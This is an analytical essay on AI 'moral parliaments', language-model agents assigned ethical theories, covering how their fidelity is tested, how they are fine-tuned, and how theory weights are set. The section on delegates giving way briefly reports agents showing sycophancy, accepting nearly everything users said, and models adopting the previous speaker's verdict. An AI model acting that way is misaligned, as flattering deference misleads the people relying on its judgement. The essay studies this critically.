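The last agent fails because the objection contains nothing that the agent didn't already know and nothing that its theory counts as relevant. A faithful agent should change its verdict only for reasons that its theory recognises. For example, a utilitarian agent that recommends lying should reconsider if it learns that the killer has already seen your friend through the window and shoots people who lie to him. Accepting a compromise in a negotiation doesn't count as a change of verdict.

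Only cases where the theories disagree can test whether an agent's verdicts follow its assigned theory. If utilitarianism and Kantianism agree on 80 of 100 test cases, an agent that has learned the shared answers and ignores its theory will score at least 80%. The other 20 cases show which theory it follows, if any.

### Which deontology?

The table depends on knowing what the assigned theory implies about lying, and deontologists disagree about that. W. D. Ross held that one duty can outweigh another, so the duty to protect a friend might defeat the duty not to lie. On threshold views, a prohibition lapses once enough is at stake. If all of these count as deontology, there is no single standard for a "deontologist" agent, and either verdict on the killer would be faithful to some version of the theory. Utilitarianism has the same problem. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in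 *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, acknowledge that much of what they label consequentialist is act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results. A rule utilitarian asks instead whether the act conforms to rules that would maximise well-being if people followed them.

A builder can have a delegate represent one version of a theory instead of a whole family, then write that version down and test the agent against it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) uses five specific theories: Kant's deontology, Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, and two theories based on agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In David Gauthier's contractarianism, morality consists of the rules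 that self-interested bargainers would accept. Someone who finds several kinds of deontology plausible can seat a delegate for each and divide the credence among them, so deontologists as a group lose no seats.

Writing down a version of a theory takes care, because a text can be thoroughly deontological and still leave the verdict in a particular case open. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-article "constitution" for each of several ethical outlooks. The deontological one is based on Kant, but it also includes a contractualist article and lets "moderate deontologists" make exceptions in catastrophes. Its examples of strictly forbidden acts include murder, torture and coercion but not lying. Two agents could both follow this text and still disagree about whether to lie to the killer at the door. Yet when Del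 Pinal and colleagues removed the labels and asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to rate the articles, both models gave them 10 out of 10 for deontology and 0 for consequentialism.

The virtue constitution is more definite but would suit few parliaments. It makes the AI's own rational flourishing the ultimate good and treats helping people as a setting in which to achieve it. That could be an ideal for an AI assistant's character, but a delegate advising a hospital should ask what a virtuous doctor or administrator would do.

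Even a careful description of a theory will leave some cases undecided, so a fair test of fidelity should use cases that the chosen version clearly settles. In other cases, the agent's answer will depend partly on what the underlying model adds.

### From a one-line instruction to fine-tuning

The simplest way to make a theory agent is to name the theory in the prompt. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to build discussion partners for science and engineering students. In their pilot sessions, instructions such as "adopt a deontological perspective" were underspecified, and the agents often gave vague or complicated answers.

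Seo and colleagues switched to detailed personas. The deontologist became a philosophy student called Hoon Park, with an age, a writing style, a short ethical background and a list of priorities. The team agreed on three ideas that each persona should raise at every stage of a discussion, then checked in simulated discussions that they all came up. They revised the personas until pilot participants found each one distinctive and typical of its outlook.

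A persona makes an agent easier to recognise, but it can add ideas from outside the theory. The description of Hoon Park, for example, says he stresses worst-case scenarios, a concern about outcomes that fits many consequentialists at least as well. Checking whether an agent mentions expected ideas also gives it credit for raising the right topics, regardless of its verdict.

A model given few-shot examples has to infer the principle from the verdicts. Five cases in which lying is wrong are compatible with Kant, Ross and most kinds of utilitarianism. If the builder adds the case of lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding, and marks the lie as wrong, that rules out most of the alternatives to Kant's theory. A few cases chosen because the theories disagree about them should therefore teach the model more than a long list of ordinary ones.

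Retrieved texts supply a theory's own arguments if the search finds the right passages, which it probably often failed to do in Chaki and colleagues' hospital debate. Philosophers also describe at length views they go on to reject, and a short extract may not make clear which view is the author's. Some results with prompts are more encouraging. According to Huang and colleagues, Zhou and others showed in 2024 that language models can understand and follow deontology and utilitarianism when given theory-specific instructions.

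Fine-tuning is more work, but it changes the model itself. Del Pinal and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful and never to refuse. They then asked it for harmful advice, such as how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. A much larger model, Hermes 3, criticised and rewrote the answers in line with one of the constitutions. Finally, they trained copies of the small model on about 1,000 examples each, half of them rewritten answers and half ordinary helpful ones. The harmful requests covered a broad range for some copies, but only harassment or only illegal acts for others.

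To find out which theory each copy had learned, the researchers asked it whether it would endorse statements such as "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response agreed with the theory being tested. The table gives the percentage that did, out of 100 statements per theory.

| Training | Sides with deontology | Sides with utilitarianism | Sides with virtue ethics |
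|---|---|---|---|
| No theory | 63 | 61 | 93 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13 | 82 | 72 |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32 | 84 | 76 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 56 | 75 | 86 |
| Deontological, broad | 63 | 16 | 80 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96 | 35 | 89 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 94 | 60 | 96 |
| Virtue, broad | 69 | 59 | 90 |
| Virtue, harassment only | 65 | 47 | 95 |
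| Virtue, illegal acts only | 60 | 69 | 91 |

The broad consequentialist model moved towards utilitarianism and sharply away from deontology, as hoped. This is impressive because it was trained to refuse harmful requests, which all of the theories would recommend. Apparently, the reasons the rewritten answers gave for refusing were enough to teach the model an outlook.

The broad deontological model agreed with deontology no more often than before training, though open disagreement fell from 26% to 12% and unclear answers rose from 11% to 25%. Its answers about utilitarianism changed much more, so it had learned what to oppose better than what to support. Deontological training on harassment alone raised agreement with deontology to 96%. A builder would have no reason to expect this from the constitution, which was the same in both cases. Each row reports only one trained model, so we don't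 know how much the figures would change if someone repeated the training.

An agent could also endorse all 100 statements and still allow the lie to the killer, because endorsing a principle is easier than applying it. Many utilitarians would agree with one of the deontological statements, "I have a duty to uphold justice and honesty in my actions".

### Reasons before and after the verdict

To check an agent's reasons, someone has to decide in advance what good reasons would look like. *MoReBench* (2025) does this with rubrics, which list criteria for what a sound analysis of a case should include or avoid. It has 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria, which Huang and colleagues say were written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, tests reasoning within particular theories, so it is closer than most tests to what a parliament needs. For the Kantian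 at the door, a rubric might require the agent to consider whether everyone could adopt a policy of lying to killers, and lower the score if the agent bases its verdict on how many people survive.

*MoReBench* finds that leading models have gaps in their moral reasoning and favour some theories over others. It also finds that neither a model's size nor its scores on other reasoning tests reliably predict how well it does. A general-purpose ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model would best represent Kantian ethics.

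Rubrics have their own weaknesses. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether benchmarks such as MoReBench are sensitive enough to detect the abilities models already have. Models including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 wrote their own rubrics for 100 MoReBench cases, and a judge model checked whether these made the same moral points as the human rubrics. The paper also warns against relying on software that measures how similar two texts are, because it is poor at detecting moral differences. It would rate "one must never lie" and "one must rarely lie" as almost identical, although the first belongs to strict Kantianism and the second could come from Ross.

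The order in which a model gives its reasons and its verdict also matters. Samway and colleagues gave many models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The groups varied in size, age, gender, social status and fitness. The models had to reason before choosing in some trials and explain their choice afterwards in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist (such as saving the most lives) and eight deontological (such as treating everyone equally).

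Samway and colleagues subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones. The difference averaged 0.230 when the explanation came after the decision, or roughly 61% consequentialist reasons to 39% deontological. When the reasoning came first, it averaged 0.052, or about 53% to 47%. On these averages, reasoning before a decision is close to evenly split, so the abstract's claim that it tends to favour deontology holds only in comparison with explanations given afterwards.

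When models reasoned before choosing, they gave more deontological reasons but made utilitarian choices more often. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. These reasons and choices can be consistent, because a model that treats all lives as equal may conclude that five matter more than one. Counting deontological words in an agent's answer is therefore a bad way to predict its vote.

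The reasons these models gave before a choice were more closely related to what they chose than the explanations they gave afterwards. None of the models had an assigned theory, so the study doesn't measure fidelity, but it does give builders a reason to ask for the reasoning first, as AMULED does. If a Kantian delegate votes first, it may then give a consequentialist defence of a choice it made on some other basis.

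### The same case in different words

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether models apply one theory consistently. They wrote four scenarios with nine questions each, three in the style of deontology, three of utilitarianism and three of virtue ethics. Three small open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) each answered all 36 questions once. Human annotators and a system based on Google's Gemini translated the answers into formal logic, and Nokhiz and colleagues looked for conflicts between the same model's answers on the same scenario and theory.

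Their headline figure is a contradiction rate of up to 78%. It comes from the deontological questions about one scenario, in which a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband and her child tells her that he is at the shop. Seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted. In many other combinations there were no conflicts at all. Adding up the results for each scenario gives 9 conflicts in 36 pairs for deontology, 7 in 36 for utilitarianism and 3 in 36 for virtue ethics, or about 18% overall. (The paper's own averages for utilitarianism and virtue ethics are somewhat higher than its figures for the separate scenarios imply.)

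These rates are hard to interpret because the questions differed in more than wording. One deontological question about the dementia case describes the lie as a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth. Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. In both, the model must then answer "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first and to telling the truth in the second. The questions also favor different sides, so the study partly measures whether a model goes along with the user.

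In another scenario, a manager has to divide a library budget between busy branches and small ones. In one utilitarian question, the small branches would gain more from the money than city users would lose. In another, an even division would reduce total library use. A faithful utilitarian should answer these questions differently because the predicted outcomes differ, but the method could count the difference as a contradiction.

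Some of the conflicts are also slight. Llama's conclusion in one answer about the dementia case was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences. Its conclusion in another was that the choice depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm, with long-term consequences in mind. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these as logically misaligned because one describes a basis for the decision and the other states an obligation. Most readers would probably see two vague answers that roughly agree. The more serious problem is that neither is very deontological. The questions were worded to suggest deontology without naming it, and the models' answers didn't follow it.

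A better experiment would name the theory in the prompt, keep the facts and the proposed act the same, and change only the phrasing. It would also repeat each question several times. If a Kantian agent allows the lie in 3 out of 10 runs with one wording, we can't learn whether wording matters from a single run in which it allows the lie with another.

### Switching theories within one answer

An agent may also change theories within a single answer. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason about 1,200 short moral scenarios in four steps. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among the five theories for each step. The theory with the most points changed between consecutive steps 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, depending on the model, and stayed the same in all four steps in only about one answer in six.

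The instructions may have caused some of this, because the third step told the models to consider several perspectives. A change of leader also doesn't mean a model abandoned its earlier theory, since the leading theory most often received around 35 of the 100 points and the other four shared the rest. If the leader were random at every step, it would change 80% of the time. The models were therefore steadier than chance but far from committed to one theory.

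Switching between ethical theories while reasoning isn't necessarily a fault in a model with no assigned theory. People often think about duties, then consequences, then character, and human annotators mostly considered the switches reasonable. Switching is a bigger problem for an agent assigned to represent one theory. If a Kantian delegate begins with the duty not to lie and ends by counting the people a lie would save, its vote may depend on which part of the reasoning came last.

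Models score lower on ordinary moral tests when told to stick to one theory. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, Huang and colleagues found that step-by-step answers matched the benchmark's labels 60.8% of the time when the models could draw on any theory and 53.4% when they had to use only one. But the labels mostly reflect common moral opinion, and the second figure is an average over all five theories. A faithful follower of Gauthier, who bases morality on self-interest, ought to disagree with common opinion fairly often, so lower accuracy on such a test could be a sign of higher fidelity. Whether the lower accuracy makes a parliament better or worse than one model depends on how the parliament combines its delegates' verdicts.

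Huang and colleagues also tried to steady the models by adjusting their internal activity during reasoning, but they estimate that this could reduce the shifts by at most about 9%.

A method from research on role-playing would help to detect such shifts in theory agents. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, assigned personalities such as "introverted" to 12 language models and had GPT-4o score every sentence of their answers from 1 to 5. From these scores they calculated how many sentences fit the persona, how much the scores varied within an answer, and how much they varied when the model answered again. The formula for consistency within an answer is

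consistency = 1 − (standard deviation of the sentence scores) × 2 / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Suppose each sentence of an answer is scored from 1 (purely consequentialist) to 5 (purely deontological). An answer with scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3 has a consistency of 1, while an answer with scores of 5, 1, 5 and 1 has the same average but a consistency of 0. In experiments by Shin and colleagues, accuracy scores for whole answers correlated strongly with sentence-by-sentence accuracy scores (0.91) but only weakly with consistency within the answer (0.40). An overall rating of how Kantian a speech sounds could therefore miss most of the switching between the two theories.

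### Giving way to other delegates

ADEPT recorded its personas' votes only after each debate, so the changed votes don't measure how often arguments changed a persona's verdict. Measuring this would also require each persona's verdict before the debate.

The most relevant evidence comes from students who used Seo and colleagues' discussion system. Forty-five undergraduates, in groups of three, discussed a fictional contact lens that records memories. Three GPT-4o agents joined each group: the deontologist, a care ethicist, and a pragmatist who emphasised feasibility. In interviews afterwards, students complained that the agents accepted almost everything they said, whatever the agent's persona. The agents tended to object only to extreme remarks, such as the claim that engineers don't have to care about ethics. The students rated their human peers higher than the agents for offering distinct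 perspectives, and their ratings of the three agents did not differ significantly.

These were impressions, and Seo and colleagues did not count how many points each agent conceded. The system also limited messages to 150 characters, which leaves little room for a rebuttal. The agents were also talking to people, and language models tend to agree with their users, a habit called sycophancy. They might resist another agent more firmly, though in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates GPT-4.1 often adopted the verdict of whichever model had spoken before it.

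Huang and colleagues found that a model was 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasion when it changed theories often during its reasoning. This is only a correlation, and the models had no theory to defend, but it suggests that a builder could check for frequent changes of theory before letting an agent into a debate.

A direct test could have each theory agent judge 100 cases privately, then judge them again under three conditions. In the first, the agent hears an argument from a rival theory that adds no new facts. In the second, it learns a fact that its own theory treats as decisive. In the third, it answers again with no new input. Suppose a Kantian agent changes its verdict on 30 cases in the first condition and 12 in the third. The rival's argument then accounts for roughly 18 changes, all of which count against the agent's fidelity. In the second condition, the agent should change its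 verdict nearly every time. Without that condition, an agent that ignores everything would get a perfect score.

### Delegates that share a model

Most parliaments built so far run all their delegates on one language model, so the delegates have the same factual beliefs and blind spots. If the model wrongly assumes that a lie to the killer would never work, the utilitarian will underestimate the benefits of lying, and the virtue ethicist may call the lie reckless. Their agreement looks like support from two theories, but it comes from the same factual mistake.

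Shared leanings matter most where the theories leave room for judgement. Utilitarianism requires an agent to count well-being but doesn't specify how bad a night of grief is for someone with dementia. Virtue ethics requires compassion and honesty but has no formula for balancing them. The model has to make these judgements, and its training will have shaped how it does so. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after training on human preferences. After this training, all four were more likely to save the larger group, and three gave more deontological reasons. Models trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist reasons than similar ordinary models in five out of six comparisons. A Kantian delegate built on one of these reasoning models may therefore start further from Kant's theory than one built on an ordinary model.

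The fine-tuning results show such a leaning directly. Before Del Pinal and colleagues taught their small model any theory, it gave the virtue-ethics answer on 93% of the statements, and the broad consequentialist version still did so on 72%. This is partly because the statements are hard to reject, since few people of any persuasion would deny wanting to be honest and brave. With a starting score this high, a high score for a virtue agent is no evidence that the builder's instructions or training had any effect.

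To allow for this, Del Pinal and colleagues calculate a model's "constitutional voice", which is the change in its agreement with its own theory minus the average change in its agreement with the other outlooks in the test, including deference to authority. The broad consequentialist model's agreement with utilitarianism rose by 21 points and its agreement with the others fell by about 28 on average, so its voice is 49. The broad deontological model scores 20, entirely because its agreement with the other outlooks fell. The broad virtue model scores −0.4, so its training gave it almost no distinct outlook.

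Running each delegate on a different model would reduce the overlap but not remove it. In Samway and colleagues' dilemmas, every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal. GPT-5, Llama and Qwen all turned towards utilitarianism at the third step of Huang and colleagues' procedure, although the wording of that step may have encouraged it. Using different models would also make it impossible to tell whether a disagreement between, say, a Kantian running on Claude and a utilitarian running on GPT-5 came from the theories or from the models.

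A builder can separate the effect of the assigned theory from that of the underlying model by running every theory on every model. With three theories and three models, this produces nine agents, three of them Kantian. If the Kantians agree with one another more than each agrees with the other agents on its own model, the theory is having the larger effect. The builder should also record each model's verdicts with no theory assigned. If a delegate repeatedly gives those same verdicts, even in cases where its theory clearly implies something else, its seats add weight to the model's default verdicts.

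## How much weight each theory gets

Two parliaments with the same delegates can reach opposite verdicts if they divide the seats differently. An example comes from the Automated Parliament, where Ouwerx and colleagues gave their evaluators 40 sample answers to moral questions. Each answer came with scores, chosen by people, for how well it fits each theory. Two of the answers take opposite sides on whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

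| Answer | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice one life to save many | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Don't sacrifice one life to save five | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, the sacrifice wins. If deontology has weight w and the other two theories split the rest evenly, the total is 0.9 − 0.8w for the sacrifice and 0.3 + 0.7w against it. The Automated Parliament chooses the answer with the highest total, and the two totals are equal at w = 0.4. Raising deontology's weight from a third to just over two fifths therefore reverses a decision about killing someone, although the sacrifice's total stays above 0.5 until deontology holds half the weight.

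Equal weights don't give the theories equal influence. Between the two answers, the utilitarian score changes by 1, the deontological score by 0.9 and the virtue score by only 0.2, so virtue ethics has a fifth as much effect on this choice as utilitarianism. That is reasonable if virtue ethicists are torn about the case, but not if the people who picked the scores were just more cautious when scoring for virtue ethics.

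### Four things a weight can mean

Suppose a hospital's decision system gives deontology a weight of 30%. The number may be the designer's credence in the theory, in which case everyone who uses the system inherits the designer's view of ethics. It may be the credence of the user making the decision, as intended by Bostrom and by Newberry and Ord. It may be the share of some group, such as philosophers or the public, who hold the theory. Or the aggregation rule may have produced it from the agents' ratings, without anyone choosing it.

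A theory's weight can differ from how likely the theory is to be correct and from how much it influences the decision. A poll in a slave-owning society could measure moral opinion perfectly and still be a poor guide to which moral views are correct. A user who sets deontology's weight to 30% may find that the formula gives it far less influence.

Developers often turn to people's opinions because nobody can settle which theory is true. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often to a place where they are harder to see. Someone still has to decide whose opinions count, how to collect and compare them, and which procedure turns them into a decision. A hospital that polls its patients will get different weights from one that polls its staff, so choosing whom to poll is itself a moral decision.

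Combining moral considerations directly also involves hidden choices. Baum and Slavkovik describe a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack. In one version, removing the post has one point in its favour, protecting children. Keeping it has two, because the picture is in the public domain and historically important. Counting points favours keeping the post, 2 to 1. But both points for keeping it concern public access, and a designer who listed them as one would get a tie.

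Baum and Slavkovik also argue that some choices belong to individuals. Someone who thinks nudity is wrong in itself may want a phone that blocks such pictures, and a setting averaged over all users would override that person's view. This makes the user's credences a natural choice of weights for a personal assistant. They fit a triage system less well, because it affects people who never chose the weights. Even there, Baum and Slavkovik think there may be good reasons to let a doctor block a decision, whatever the theories' totals are.

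### The counting problem

Suppose a builder replaces the deontologist in the sacrifice case with two delegates, a Kantian and a follower of Ross. Both score the two answers as the deontologist did, and all four delegates have equal weight. The sacrifice now gets 0.5 and the refusal gets 0.65, so the verdict reverses. Deontology now has twice the weight of each other theory, even though nobody has become more confident in it.

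The simplest fix is to set the credence for deontology first and then divide it among the variants. The Kantian and the follower of Ross each get a credence of one sixth, and the totals return to 0.63 and 0.53. This works for a weighted sum however many variants a theory has. Ouwerx and colleagues hope that their parliament will be unaffected by such subdivisions, and this holds for its scoring formula as long as the builder divides the credence.

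Splitting a theory between two delegates gives it more influence in the earlier stages of the design, even if its total weight stays the same, because each delegate writes one opening answer and revises all the others, whatever its credence. Two deontologists with a sixth of the weight each would write two of the four opening answers, and both would revise the utilitarian's. Debates have the same problem, since halving a delegate's seats doesn't halve the length of its speeches. The builder could let the two deontologists share one turn and vote separately afterwards.

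Dividing credence by family also requires someone to decide what the families are. AMULED's prompt lists 21 theories in five families, with five under consequentialism and four under each of the others. If each family gets 20%, split equally among its theories, Kantian ethics gets 5% and classical utilitarianism gets 4%. If all theories are weighted equally instead, each gets about 4.8%, and consequentialism's total rises to about 24%.

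The boundaries between families are also debatable. AMULED puts Rawls's theory under social justice, though many philosophers would call it deontological. Merging those two families would leave four families instead of five, and with equal weights, their combined share would fall from 40% to 25%.

A builder could try to avoid relying on labels by giving less weight to agents that reach similar verdicts. Voting theorists have a related principle, independence of clones, which Baum and Slavkovik describe as relatively uncontroversial, but it protects an election against near-copies of a candidate, and here the copies are voters. Discounting similar voters would catch duplicates whatever their labels, but it could also penalise real agreement. If a Kantian and a virtue ethicist both condemn torture for different reasons, their agreement should count for more than two copies of the same Kantian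 argument. The builder would therefore have to measure similarity over many varied cases, so that agents that agree about torture but disagree about lying and charity are not treated as duplicates.

### Weights that nobody set

Most builders weight the theories equally. Takeshita and colleagues gave their three classifiers equal credence, and Zohny gave each persona one vote. Ouwerx and colleagues include credences in their formula, but they use none in their experiment and leave suitable weightings to further research. Dubey and colleagues tested a weighted average as an alternative to AMULED's own rule and set every weight to 1 "for simplicity".

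Giving five families of theories 20% each is as much a claim about ethics as any other division. Dubey and colleagues suggest that later versions could learn weights from human feedback in different cultures. For example, care might count for more in collectivist societies and rules for more in legalistic ones. Such weights would measure what people in those societies believe, not how likely the theories are to be correct.

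AMULED's rule starts five agents at equal weight, then gives an agent less weight the more its ratings diverge, on average, from the other agents' ratings. Suppose four agents rate action L at 0.6 and action R at 0.4, while the fifth gives the opposite ratings. Each agent in the majority matches three others and diverges from the dissenter by some amount J, so its average divergence is J/4. The dissenter diverges by J from all four others, so its average is J.

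The rule uses the inverse of these averages, so the weights are in the ratio 4 : 4 : 4 : 4 : 1. The dissenter gets 1/17 of the influence, or about 6%, instead of the 20% it would get under equal weighting. The entropy factor is the same for all five agents here, so it doesn't change the result. J cancels out, so the dissenter loses just as much influence when the ratings are 0.51 and 0.49 as when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

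When agents form two opposing camps like these, each camp's influence is proportional to the square of its size. Two agents facing three have 4/13 of the influence, or about 31%, instead of the 40% they would have under equal weights. This makes the counting problem worse. A lone consequentialist and a lone deontologist have equal influence, but adding an identical copy of the consequentialist changes the ratio to 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

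Splitting the credence between the copies helps less here than in a weighted sum. Even with half the credence each, the two consequentialists would together have twice the deontologist's influence, because each makes the other look more credible. To correct this, the builder would also have to weight an agent's divergence from each other agent by that other agent's credence.

Builders can look for hidden weights by removing one delegate at a time and counting how many decisions change. If removing the utilitarian changes 30 decisions out of 100 and removing the deontologist changes 2, the utilitarian has more influence in practice, even if their official weights are equal.

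### Weights from surveys

A builder can take the weights from an existing survey. For philosophers' views, the obvious source is the PhilPapers Survey. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* (Bourget and Chalmers) summarises the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. The first survey, in 2009, covered 931 philosophers and 30 questions (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*).

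In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, Bourget and Chalmers note that philosophers often cite a view's popularity to justify whether to take it seriously. Popularity is a reason to give a theory a seat, but it doesn't determine how many seats the theory should have.

The survey also wouldn't provide weights for some delegates. The item on normative ethics in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* offers consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology but not care ethics, so the builder would have to find a weight for a care ethicist elsewhere. The options also don't separate Kant's deontology from Ross's, or act utilitarianism from rule utilitarianism. The respondents came mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia, which matters if the parliament is meant to include Confucian or Ubuntu ethics, as two of AMULED's families do.

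The share of people who choose a theory can also be very different from their average credence in it. If 100 philosophers each have 51% credence in virtue ethics and 49% in consequentialism, and each names the theory they think more likely, the survey will show 100% support for virtue ethics. A parliament based on that result would give consequentialism no weight, even though every philosopher had 49% credence in it. Asking each respondent to divide 100 points among the theories would avoid this.

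The PhilPapers Survey also includes a question about whether one should push a man off a footbridge to save five people, so a builder could compare the parliament's verdict on that case with the philosophers' answers. If the two conflict, the builder can't tell from the survey which to follow, because some respondents may accept a theory in general but reject what it implies in this case.

The choice of group can matter more than any of this. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Roughly 67% identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with another form of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. If we apply only the figures for utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology to the sacrifice case, the sacrifice wins by 0.94 to 0.11, whereas the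 parliament with equal weights was almost evenly divided.

### Weights set by the user

Rethink Priorities used the survey to demonstrate its Moral Parliament Tool, a website that helps donors decide how to divide their money. The tool's delegates are sets of numbers instead of language models, but it shows what happens when users decide how many seats each theory gets. A user who finds Kantianism and common sense equally plausible, for instance, could give each ten delegates.

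Each worldview in the tool has scores from 0 to 1 for how much things such as animals, future people or justice matter, along with an attitude to risk. Each of 19 hypothetical charitable projects has scores for whom it helps and how. The tool combines the two sets of scores to calculate how strongly each worldview supports each project, and the user then picks a method for reaching a joint decision.

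Rethink Priorities used some judgement to turn the survey into seats. It gave two thirds of the seats to utilitarians of various kinds, about a quarter of them negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering. The rest went to views further from utilitarianism. Many of these seats went to egalitarianism, to represent effective altruists who focus on animals. The tool then divided money among nine projects.

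| Method | Result with the same seats |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Large projects to prevent global catastrophes |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A spread across causes |
| Nash bargaining | The widest spread, along with a method in which each worldview spends its own share |

So choosing credences carefully settles only part of the decision. Estimates of fact also affect it. In another example, where all worldviews had equal seats, a project to raise public awareness of existential threats did poorly under three methods. When Rethink Priorities made the project's assumed scale ten times larger, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not.

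Many users wouldn't know what numbers to enter. A funding proposal on the website Manifund, *moral parliament tool extensions for donor advising*, acknowledges this and suggests a short quiz. A quiz is easier than a list of percentages, but whoever writes it gains influence over the weights, because a quiz with ten questions about suffering and two about promises could make users look more utilitarian than they are.

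In a later guide to the tool, Rethink Priorities also let the number of delegates reflect how much weight different stakeholders deserve. If half the seats in a family's parliament are Kantian, that could then mean either that half the family are convinced Kantians or that everyone is half convinced. Outvoting the Kantians overrides particular people only in the first case, where those people may have a claim to part of the money.

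### Weights taken from a model

A builder could also let the language model set the weights, on the grounds that its training data includes more moral philosophy than most users have read. The closest evidence is Dubey and colleagues' test of GPT-4o-mini with no credences in the prompt. The model woke more sleeping babies and soothed fewer crying ones than the five theory agents did.

The model's default results did not lie among those of the five families. A blend of the families probably would have, so leaving out the credences apparently doesn't make a model average the theories. This evidence comes from only one small model on one task, and that model's spatial reasoning sometimes failed.

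Asking the model for numbers is no better unless the numbers describe how it judges. A builder could check this by having theory agents score a few hundred cases, then finding the weights that best reproduce the verdicts the same model gives when it isn't assigned a theory. If the model's stated credence in deontology is 40% but the best-fitting weight is 10%, the stated figure is of little use. Even an accurate figure would partly reflect how the company trained the model, since Samway and colleagues found that training on human preferences shifts both the choices models make and the reasons they give. The weights could therefore change with the next release, without any new argument about ethics.

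### Adjusting the weights to the case

All these methods set the weights before anyone knows the details of the decision. Szabo and Modgil propose adjusting the weights for each case, and even for each option, so that a theory loses credence where its judgment is unreliable. This would happen to utilitarianism when consequences are hard to predict, and to rule-based theories in situations the rules weren't written for, such as an ambulance needing to enter a park that bans vehicles.

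In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a store of insulin. It starts with 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Because of the doubt about the blockade, utilitarianism gets a reliability score of 0.1 for saving the insulin. All the other reliability scores are 1.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
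| Credence for the insulin option, by multiplying | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Credence for the insulin option, by taking the minimum | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Credence for the patient option | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value of saving the insulin | 1 | 0 |
| Value of saving the patient | 0 | 3 |

The first method multiplies each credence by its reliability score, which gives 0.06 and 0.4, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The second uses the smaller of the credence and the reliability score, which gives 0.1 and 0.4 before rescaling. With the second method, the insulin scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the patient scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient.

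It would have saved the patient anyway, because without adjustment the insulin scores 0.6 and saving the patient scores 1.2. The adjustment would matter if deontology valued saving the patient at 1 instead of 3. The insulin would then win 0.6 to 0.4 without adjustment, but lose with either method of adjustment.

The robot's doubt about the blockade is about facts, and utilitarians already have a way to handle that. Baum and Slavkovik give a formula that keeps this doubt separate from doubt about which theory is right. For each theory and each possible situation, it multiplies an option's value by the joint probability of that theory and situation, then adds up the results. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the blockade will end soon and make the insulin worthless. The utilitarian value of saving the insulin falls from 1 to 0.5. Utilitarianism keeps its credence of 0.6, so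 the option's total falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

Szabo and Modgil's methods instead give deontology the credence that utilitarianism loses, although the robot has learned nothing about deontology. This is harmless in their example because saving the insulin has a value of 0 under deontology. If that value were −1, multiplying would lower the total from 0.2 to −0.74. Half of that drop would occur because the negative value under deontology would count for more than twice as much as before.

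A rough discount may still be the best a small robot in a fire can do, since it may have no time to work out a sensible probability for the blockade. But someone has to choose the 0.1, and Szabo and Modgil prove that, with suitable reliability scores, either method can turn any starting credences into any others. Whoever sets the scores could therefore cancel out a user's choices or a survey's results. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences in either way, or that machines should.

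### How far the weights can move

Nobody can justify a credence of exactly 0.4, so it is more useful to do a sensitivity analysis, which finds how far the weights could move before the verdict changed. In the robot's case, without any adjustment, the patient wins as long as deontology has more than 25% of the credence. If the robot adjusts by multiplying, the threshold is about 13%. The adjustment therefore changes the decision only when the credence in deontology is between about 13% and 25%, well below Szabo and Modgil's starting figure of 40%.

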